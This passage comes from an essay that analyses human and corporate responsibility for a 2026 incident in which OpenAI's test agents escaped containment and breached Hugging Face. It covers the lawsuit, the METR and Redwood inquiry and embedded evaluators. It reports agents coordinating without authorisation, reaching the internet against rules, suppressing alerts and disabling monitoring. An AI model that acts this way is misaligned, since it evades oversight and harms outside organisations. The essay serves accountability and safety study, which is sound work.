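Little is public about the team that noticed the problem in May. OpenAI calls the internet access "disallowed", so there was some containment rule, but it may not have told employees what to do when a model broke it. OpenAI hasn't said whether the team told anyone, or whether it could have stopped the work itself. Carrying on probably did harm, because OpenAI trained the model mainly responsible for the attack while the messages and the internet access were available. Stopping in May might have kept the model from learning to use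 them.

### The on-call decision

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking test. They also found the messages and the agents' route into the wider network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

In the on-call staff's defence, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had deliberately switched some safeguards off, so an alert about hacking could easily have looked like the test working as planned. It was also a Saturday, when there may have been fewer colleagues to consult. The on-call staff only gave advice, and OpenAI doesn't say who received it or who would have made the final decision.

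The case against the responders is that the agents were supposed to be isolated, and the responders already knew enough to see that something had gone wrong with the isolation. A hacking test permits a model to attack only its assigned target, not the network around it. Pausing would have caused OpenAI some delay.

An investigator using Reason's decision tree would probably clear the people who gave the advice. No public evidence suggests that they knowingly broke a procedure, so the investigator would ask whether comparable colleagues might have done the same. The team in May apparently did the same after seeing much the same thing. On that evidence, the advice was an honest mistake, and the investigator would classify it as blameless or system-induced.

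But the substitution test works badly if all the colleagues are used to the same danger. OpenAI describes cheating by its models as a long-standing problem it is constantly trying to reduce, and staff who see it every week may stop asking what a new instance means. That would be normalisation of deviance, though two episodes a month apart are weak evidence for it. A fairer test of OpenAI's practices would compare its staff with responders at a company that treats any escape from a test environment as an emergency.

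### The restart in July

By 5 July OpenAI had much stronger evidence of danger. Responders investigating the failed service found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes that gave the intruder lasting control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and told the software's developer about the vulnerability. Hacking tests resumed two days later.

The tests had stopped, so somebody presumably approved restarting them. OpenAI says only that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message system at the time or realise how much the agents' communication mattered.

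The leaders' ignorance of the messages is a weaker excuse than it first appears, because their own on-call staff had found them eight days earlier. Thompson would ask whether the leaders should have known. When agents have taken over a service, an obvious question is whether anyone has seen earlier signs of trouble there. If the leaders didn't ask, they are responsible for that omission. If they asked and nobody could find the answer, the fault lies mainly in how OpenAI kept and shared its records, though somebody was in charge of that too.

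Agents had reached the internet again by 8 July, through a different flaw. The leaders have one good defence, which is that neither OpenAI nor the software's developer knew about this flaw, so nobody could have listed it for repair. But people who have just discovered one unknown flaw have reason to expect another, particularly when they are testing models that are good at finding them. It would have been prudent to keep the tests suspended until control of that service no longer gave agents a way out.

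Miller's warning reached Uber's executives before the crash, so they had to answer for how they responded to it. According to OpenAI, the warnings inside the company did not reach its executives, so they have to answer for running a company in which that happened.

### A broken rule or a missing one

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. In August it said it was adding a misalignment protocol to the plan, working out which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, and clarifying who decides to pause or restart a system. These changes suggest that the plan hadn't clearly told staff in May to stop the work. OpenAI's explanation is that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which seems plausible. A security team could see the messages as a quirk of the model for researchers to sort out, while researchers could assume that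 security would deal with the internet access.

OpenAI's frontier safety framework may not have helped either. The passage that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", but only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model mainly responsible for the attack. The requirement might therefore not have applied to that model, even under The Midas Project's stricter reading.

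The public evidence shows that OpenAI's containment failed, but not that any employee violated a rule. This doesn't clear the company, because someone could have written a rule for when to stop tests. OpenAI's leaders were in the best position to write one. They had more reason than the on-call staff to decide this in advance, because they ran an organisation that tested capable hacking models with safeguards off.

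OpenAI has described its failure in two ways. In the technical report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post summarising the report, it wrote that they "should have". By writing "should", OpenAI conceded that it fell short of a standard, though it didn't identify who was responsible, whereas "could" is compatible with everyone having behaved reasonably. The difference may be an accident of editing or reflect legal caution, since outside lawyers were helping with the response. In either version, hindsight is a poor excuse for not responding earlier to the signals that staff saw and discussed at the time.

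### OpenAI's new rules for stopping work

OpenAI's reforms include three changes to how staff decide whether to stop:

- Severity triggers will specify which behaviour staff must escalate and what response each level requires. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.
- Decision rights will specify who may pause or end the work, isolate systems, notify affected organisations and approve a restart.
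- The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

OpenAI's wording means that people still have to pause the work if problems are unresolved, though CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reported that the pause would be automatic. When OpenAI published the report, it was still building a system to end tests if nobody answered a page.

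The time limit would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June. The on-call staff seem to have asked whether the evidence was bad enough to stop the test. The new rule would have required them to show that the alert was false, which they couldn't have done because they had correctly traced it to something real. The triggers should also have caught the May observation, since unauthorised coordination is one of OpenAI's examples.

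The reforms do less to prevent a repeat of the 7 July restart. Naming the person who approves a restart is an improvement because it makes that person answerable for it. But OpenAI hasn't published what the approver must check first, and an approver who doesn't know about earlier warnings could make the same decision again.

OpenAI also says that its current monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have paged security staff more than a day before the break-in. But on-call staff had two weeks' notice, so detection was only part of the problem. A page would have achieved little if the person answering it had again decided that the test could continue.

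### Workload, incentives and authority

Better procedures can still fail if staff have no time to follow them. OpenAI hasn't published its alert figures, but suppose, for illustration, that its monitors raise 40 serious alerts a week and each takes three specialists half an hour. Those alerts would take 60 hours of specialist time a week, mostly spent on false alarms if the monitors are sensitive. The company would then be under pressure to classify fewer alerts as serious, and the 30-minute rule would apply less often even though it hadn't formally changed. The alerts of 5 and 19 July both came on Sundays, so weekend cover matters as much as the average workload. OpenAI has promised to invest "significantly more" in intervening quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), but the report contains no staffing plan for the people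 who will respond to alerts.

The 30-minute rule does more for incentives. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, C the cost of a pause, and H the harm from letting a real problem continue. Considering everyone affected, staff should pause whenever

p × H > C

If the harm from letting a real problem continue (H) is 200 times the harm from a pause (C), a test should be paused whenever the chance of a real problem is above 0.5 per cent. An on-call employee may weigh these harms very differently. If she pauses a test for nothing, her colleagues lose a day's work and can complain to her, whereas much of the harm from an escape falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face. Requiring a pause in doubtful cases protects her, because she can point to the rule. It also means that an employee who lets a test continue has to justify doing so.

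That protection will weaken if managers treat a needless pause as poor judgement, because responders will learn to find alerts "conclusively" false. OpenAI's published plan doesn't address this, or how deadlines and performance reviews affect the research teams that help to judge the alerts. A team that admits an alert is unresolved could lose time on its own project.

OpenAI says that the staff it pages have the authority to end the experiments concerned, which was unclear on 27 June. It hasn't said whether a senior researcher can overrule them. Staff also need the means to stop experiments. By 23 July they had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of research models involved, but on 29 July they shut down another that they had missed. OpenAI is building tools to find and stop tests across the company, and its leaders will have to give responders access to them.

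A deadline that starts with an alert only works if the alert arrives. OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Employees who notice something odd are the obvious backup, and OpenAI plans to cover their reports in its escalation protocol. But this may not be enough, since employees were also the ones who noticed in May.

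### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others the state has not yet identified.

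International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains the two legal claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe testing could harm so many people and organisations that its benefits to society don't justify the risk.

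Neither claim requires the state to find an employee who broke a company rule, so both are well suited to a case in which the main failure may have been that the company had no relevant rule. SB 53 obliges a developer to follow its published framework, which helps little if the framework didn't cover the tests. The deception claim depends on whether OpenAI's public statements matched what it did. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding tools, not research tests. Whether this made its assurances misleading will depend on their exact wording.

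Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. He says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK notes that this does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both named companies, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than a fine of that size.

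OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards, notified the organisations affected, and published both its own report and an independent one, according to The Vanguard USA. If every major lab had identified the problem, that is a reason to investigate the others, but it also suggests that OpenAI could have foreseen it. The fact that other companies run the same risk doesn't show that running it is prudent.

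The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Bonta began a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. The Vanguard USA quotes his complaint that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can give many briefings without handing over the documents investigators would need to check them.

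Bonta's account and OpenAI's technical report also differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack. Bonta says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff found the stolen credentials and contacted Hugging Face the next day. In both accounts, OpenAI found out days after the break-in had ended.

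### Whether culture made the attack predictable

Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. The claims that the attack was predictable and that OpenAI's culture caused it need different evidence. An attack can be predictable even at a company with a good culture, if careful people misunderstand a new kind of risk, and a bad culture may have little to do with a particular attack.

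The evidence that the incident was predictable is fairly strong. OpenAI calls it an outlier that resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": some of the test's tasks were impossible, the models were unusually persistent, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal. But responders had already seen the messages and the unauthorised network activity in June. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, which it could presumably have checked earlier. Although nobody could have predicted the exact flaw that the agents would use or that they would choose Hugging Face, OpenAI had good reason by 7 July to expect that they would try to get out again.

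There is much less evidence about culture. Two groups of staff let the work continue after seeing agents do things they shouldn't, and OpenAI restarted its tests within two days of discovering a serious compromise. A culture of speed would explain both, and would fit employees' earlier complaints that the company had rushed its tests of GPT-4o. Unfamiliarity with a new type of incident, poor handovers between teams, or too few staff on duty at a weekend would also explain them. To decide between these explanations, a court would need to know why the on-call staff gave the advice they did, whether a deadline influenced the restart, and whether leaders had turned down requests for better monitoring. Evidence about the other incidents would also help, if the state can show when staff learned of each one and what they did about it.

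Bonta has varied in how he describes what people at OpenAI knew. In the complaint, he alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Six days later, he wrote in his newsletter that it had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Disregarding a warning is closer to recklessness than missing one is. On OpenAI's account, the on-call staff saw the warning and misjudged it, while the leaders missed it. If so, it would be misleading to treat the leaders as knowing what the on-call staff knew and blame them for ignoring the warning, though they may still be at fault for not knowing about it.

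Bonta has said that "the people who create and operate these machines" must accept responsibility (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*), but California has so far sued only OpenAI and no individuals. Arizona's prosecutors did the opposite in the Uber case, charging the operator and not the company. California's approach is probably fairer to the on-call staff, but it means the executives who decided how OpenAI ran its tests don't yet have to defend those decisions personally.

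The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the wider industry, and 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. Daniel Ho, who teaches law at Stanford, told Myrow that California's case could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened", because each side can require the other to hand over evidence before trial. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling first.

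## Who investigates an incident: Cruise, Hugging Face and Anthropic

Nearly everything the public knows about staff decisions at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI. The company decides how much to reveal about its own managers, so it matters who else can investigate. A federal agency chose the investigators and questions after Uber's crash, but the companies themselves chose them after an accident at the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023 and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

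### The law firm that investigated Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). She was seriously injured.

Cruise briefed regulators and other officials the next day. Its staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but internet problems kept freezing it. According to Cruise's summary of the investigation, the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the investigators concluded Cruise's employees "remained silent" about what the regulators probably couldn't see.

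California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. Cruise's board hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan to investigate, and three months later the firm produced a 195-page report. The firm had interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 internal documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*).

The law firm called the loss of the permit a "self-inflicted wound by certain senior Cruise leadership and employees" (quoted in EV InFocus, *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry*). It found that leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that Cruise's car had caused the accident, so officials heard about the other driver but not about the dragging. *Cruise's Handling of the October Incident* (Ziniti, 2024) notes that for hours after the full footage became available, none of the 75 employees in the crisis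 chat channel watched it. Carscoops adds that Cruise failed to gather information from key witnesses and disbanded a response team soon after the collision.

These findings help to divide responsibility. With 75 people in one channel, each could assume that somebody else had watched the video, which is an example of the problem of many hands. Whoever ran the response should have solved this by assigning one named person to watch it and report back. Ziniti is sympathetic to the staff, and says it is far easier to write memos afterwards than to work out what happened in the middle of a crisis. That's a fair defence of many decisions made that night, but the need to watch the video was clear at the time.

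The law firm's conclusion that Cruise's leaders and employees did not intentionally deceive regulators is harder to assess. According to Fortune (2024), the investigators wrote that Cruise at first thought it had shown California regulators the relevant part of the video. Anyone who believed this made an honest mistake. But an employee who saw the video freeze, knew what it contained and kept quiet was making a choice, even if nobody had told them to hide anything. Quinn Emanuel thought this silence didn't quite amount to concealing the truth. It may well be right, but the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were both investigating its client at the time, so this was probably the most useful finding in the report for Cruise, although it did not bind either agency.

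By the time the report came out, nine senior figures had left Cruise, including its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the company had cut 24 per cent of its workforce. The report's criticism of leaders who had already left did the new management little harm, and might even have helped it win back its permit. The criticism could still be accurate, but a report on people who were still in charge would have been a better test of the law firm's independence.

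Cruise also faced a possible fine of $1.5 million over allegations of a cover-up, and offered to pay $75,000 instead. A judge handling the case for California's utilities regulator ordered Cruise to attach the law firm's report to its request for settlement approval. This allowed the regulator to compare Cruise's offer with the findings of the private investigation.

### Two research groups at OpenAI

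The outside investigators at OpenAI were scientists rather than lawyers. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research is a group that studies how to keep such models under control. On 29 July 2026, both organisations agreed with OpenAI to study the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

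OpenAI gave the investigators more access than it had first planned. The original visit was planned for two days and covered about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they ended up with about 1,300 transcripts. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask OpenAI for any further data.

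The three-person team had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR wrote that it had not caught the model lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. An accident investigator would not normally rely on one of the parties to summarise the evidence, although the team could hardly have finished in six days without this help.

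The investigators answered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had requested the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

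OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. That period included the on-call staff's advice, the discovery of the intruder and the restart, but not what a team had noticed in May or how OpenAI responded after the attack. It would have allowed an inquiry into staff decisions, but none of the seven questions covered what any employee knew or decided. METR records that OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments" on 7 July, but does not identify who gave it. With investigators already on site, an eighth question could have covered who approved the restart and what they had been told.

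OpenAI also had a good deal of control over the text. METR and Redwood could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than a hundred. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

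METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that this concern had influenced its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. Refusing payment doesn't remove this kind of dependence, because METR still needs the companies to give it access.

People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, said he had warned that METR wouldn't get enough access. Judging by the seven questions, Korbak was right to worry, though the most serious gap was about who approved a restart,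 which had little to do with intellectual property.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It was 37 pages long and the outsiders' report was 91, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was outside the scope of METR's work. Readers therefore got an independent account of the agents, but only OpenAI's own unverified account of the people in charge of them.

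### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, a day after OpenAI reached its agreement with METR, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. It had reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that in six of them its models had reached the live systems of three outside organisations, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. The tests took place in an environment operated by Irregular, the security firm that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

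Anthropic deserves credit for the search, since anyone was unlikely to come across six runs in 141,006, about one in 23,500, by chance. But it was investigating itself, so it chose which records to search and what to count as an incident. An explanation that ends with a configuration error also leaves out the person who set up the network and the person who decided that the tests were ready to start.

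In September, Anthropic asked METR to investigate the incidents independently.

### Whether hiring a contractor transfers responsibility

Suppose an engineer at Irregular forgot to close the connection. Configuring the environment was Irregular's job, so the engineer made the error, and Irregular is responsible for whatever checks should have caught it. Anthropic might say that it hired specialists because they were better at configuring such environments than its own staff.

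That argument applies to the configuration but not to Anthropic's own decisions. According to TechFeed, the models were running without Anthropic's standard monitoring and without the software that normally detects misuse for hacking. There can be good reasons to switch these off, since a test of hacking ability won't reveal much if a filter blocks the hacking. But without them, the isolation of the network was the main protection for outsiders, which gave Anthropic a stronger reason to check it. Anthropic also told its models, as fact, that there was no internet connection. If nobody at Anthropic had verified this, the company was only assuming that its main safeguard was in place.

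A written assurance from Irregular would improve Anthropic's position. It is reasonable to trust a competent contractor up to a point, and an assurance would make Anthropic's false belief look more like an honest mistake. But the easier the belief was to check, the less the assurance would help. Either company could have checked before the tests began whether the environment had a working internet connection, which would have taken very little effort compared with more than 140,000 test runs. If each company thought the other had checked, both were at fault for not settling whose job it was.

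The three organisations had hired neither Anthropic nor Irregular, so they can reasonably expect answers from both, however the two companies divided the work. A company that hires a contractor to run tests therefore remains responsible for them, and the contractor becomes responsible too. When one firm tests models for several developers, a flaw in its usual setup could affect all of them, and each developer might see only its own incident.

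### What the three investigations could find out about people

The three investigations differed much more in what they asked than in who paid for them.

| | Cruise | OpenAI | Anthropic, July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who ordered it | Cruise's board | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who did it | A law firm | METR and Redwood Research | Anthropic |
| Main evidence | 88 interviews and over 200,000 documents | About 1,300 transcripts and talks with nine researchers | 141,006 test runs |
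| Main question | How did Cruise deal with regulators? | What did the agents do, and why? | Did models reach real systems? |
| Who controlled publication | Cruise, though a judge ordered it to file the report | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Anthropic |
| Explanation involving people | Poor leadership, but no intent to deceive | Outside the agreed questions | A configuration error |

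The law firm had the most obvious conflict of interest, since its client was paying it. Yet it found out far more about people than the unpaid scientists at METR and Redwood did, because its investigation covered management and it could read internal documents and interview dozens of staff. The scientists were better qualified to work out why the agents behaved as they did, but their agreement didn't let them investigate the managers. Taking no money from a company is a good sign, but it doesn't make up for a narrow investigation.

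A board can ask its law firm to examine executives, but it is unlikely to ask the firm whether the board itself set the wrong priorities or appointed the wrong chief executive.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

In late July, METR published a plan for independent investigations, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Under the plan, AI companies would log every incident in which agents clearly acted against the intentions of their developers or users, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

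An investigation would first examine the misbehaviour, including which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the developer's remedies would address that cause. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

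The work at OpenAI was of the narrower kind. Six of its seven questions closely resembled questions in METR's plan, but it left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how much worse it could have been.

Companies would need a rule for deciding which incidents to investigate in depth. METR had already documented 44 incidents in a report that May. A developer that picks its own cases can choose those with the least embarrassing explanations. One solution is to set the criteria in advance, for example by requiring an independent investigation whenever a model enters an outside organisation's systems. That rule would have covered both the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three cases.

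METR's proposal also uses "root cause" in a narrower sense than accident investigators do. Suppose its researchers found that OpenAI's models had learned to break out because certain training tasks rewarded it. That would explain the models' behaviour and might help prevent a repeat. An accident investigator would also ask why OpenAI had kept those tasks, whether anyone had objected, and whether the person responsible for checking them had time to do so. After Uber's crash, the NTSB explained both the software's failure and the company's decisions. METR's plan is strong on the first type of explanation. It includes interviews with staff, but doesn't seem designed to produce the second type.

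*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws on aviation, health care and industry, where formal reporting systems collect extensive data on near misses as well as accidents. Investigators there can study a single case closely or look for patterns across many. Comparing incidents would also help determine responsibility. One badly judged restart could be an individual's error, but if six developers all restarted too early, that would suggest a common pressure on the people making the decision.

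### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, both companies began giving outsiders longer-term access. This could help with incident investigations, because someone who already knows a company's systems can start work immediately.

Anthropic went further and started giving a METR team "employee-like access", which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026. It argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let outsiders see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. In October OpenAI disclosed a pilot it had run with METR and Redwood, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

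Apollo Research has published the most detail about its terms. Its team is the same size as METR's at Anthropic, which makes the two arrangements easy to compare.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
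| Staff | Employees should share information, except in restricted categories | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR may challenge them publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Veto over findings | None on risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |

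Most of the details about Anthropic come from *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters article published by NDTV. The details about OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements collected in Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but he argues that it falls short of Altman's promise in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal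 messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved.

These limits may be tolerable when Apollo is assessing a model, because it can run its own tests and the model's behaviour doesn't depend on what employees say about it. They are much more serious when Apollo is trying to find out why managers made a decision. Suppose an on-call employee wants to tell Apollo that she advised against stopping a test because her manager had complained about the last pause. If OpenAI hasn't approved her in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation with her. Apollo can then publish what she says only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it some other way. The obvious proof would be the manager's messages on Slack.

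The confirmation rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can misremember things or repeat rumours, and a company shouldn't have to read an unverified accusation against a manager in an official-looking report. Apollo may also say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and explain how that limits its conclusions. But the employee still has to identify herself to her employer before anyone investigates. In terms of the disclosure inequality, she faces the whole penalty for speaking up, while her chance of changing anything depends on the company's cooperation.

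Anthropic's arrangement has limits too. The company chose METR, as OpenAI chose its assessors, and experts told Reuters that choosing assessors this way weakens their independence. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic is also setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, unlike METR, need its approval to publish. Within those limits, though, the word "practices" is broad enough to include how managers respond to warnings, and Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about those practices.

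The shorter arrangements at OpenAI are less suited to investigating incidents. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to that of a consultant than an investigator.

### Confidentiality, legal privilege and speed

Companies have good reasons to keep some information from investigators. A description of how a safeguard failed could help an attacker, and a competitor could exploit details of how a company trains its models. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, as a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. Excluding a whole category, such as model design, from an investigation therefore protects the company's secrets but could hide what caused the incident.

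It would be better to limit what investigators publish than what they see. Anthropic largely justifies its own programme this way. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, but a company could deal with that by letting one or two investigators read the most sensitive files on its premises and tell their colleagues only whether anything in them changes the conclusions. This seems a small risk to take after a serious incident, when otherwise nobody outside the company could check its explanation.

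Legal privilege is more awkward because it generally protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers about legal advice, so that clients can speak frankly. After an incident, a company often asks lawyers to run the internal investigation, so the most revealing interviews may be privileged. An embedded assessor who can't see privileged material could therefore have excellent access most of the time but poor access just after an accident. In the United States, the privilege belongs to the company, not the employees its lawyers interview, so the company can waive it. Cruise let outsiders read what its lawyers found by publishing the law firm's report, but a company expecting lawsuits will hesitate to do the same. The ban on using NTSB reports in civil suits for damages removes part of that worry, but AI investigations have no such protection.

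How much speed matters depends on what the findings are for. METR and Redwood published four weeks after agreeing terms, the law firm took three months, and the NTSB took about twenty months to investigate the Uber crash. No outside report could have been ready in time to inform OpenAI's decision to restart its tests, though an assessor already on site might have asked why a two-day pause was long enough.

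Fast investigations also miss things. On their first visit to OpenAI, METR and Redwood had less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually saw, and METR says its understanding deepened substantially on both later visits. Evidence can also disappear before investigators see it. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service that its agents had been abusing, and it says this erased all the messages they had left there. The repair was sensible, but copying the old records first would have let investigators see how much the staff could have known in June. A company can keep the advantages of speed by preserving everything immediately, publishing the basic facts within weeks, and letting investigators finish later.

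### Criteria for an independent review

An outsider reading a report on a serious breach could check whether the investigation met these conditions:

- Someone other than the managers under review chose the investigators and agreed their questions. A board can do this for executives, but a regulator would be better if the board's own decisions may have contributed.
- The questions covered people as well as models. At a minimum, they asked who received each warning, who could have stopped the work, and who approved carrying on.
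- Staff could speak to the investigators without their employer learning who had done so.
- The investigators had the final say over their conclusions. The company could remove only the kinds of information agreed in advance, and a neutral person who had read the full text settled any disputes.
- Someone with power over the company received the findings and had to respond to them.

Owning shares in the company or being paid by it would also count against an investigator. Anthropic lists independence among its criteria for evaluators and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. That is sensible, but METR's comments on its work at OpenAI suggest that the prospect of losing access can also affect independence. A regulator that guaranteed access after every serious incident would reduce this pressure, because investigators would no longer need the company to invite them back.

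None of the investigations here meets all five conditions. Quinn Emanuel asked about people, and a judge could use its findings, but Cruise's own lawyers conducted the interviews. METR's arrangement at Anthropic best meets the condition on publication, though nobody outside Anthropic has to act on what METR finds. The easiest improvement would be to ask who approved a restart, which reveals no trade secrets and needs no new law.

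Confidential conversations with staff are harder to arrange, because a company also has a legitimate interest in knowing who is passing its secrets to outsiders. Korbak, who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, wants companies to write clear rules for how employees may talk to auditors. He said this after OpenAI had dismissed him for how he communicated with an outsider.

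## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers say this was a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. Information-handling rules are safety procedures, but enforcing them badly can make a company less safe, because employees who see a danger need to discuss it, sometimes with people outside the company.

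### What happened before the dismissals

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a "chain of thought", before they answer, and staff can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak co-led a 2025 paper urging companies to preserve this ability, according to the Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. By the summer of 2026, some staff at AI companies were discussing model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less.

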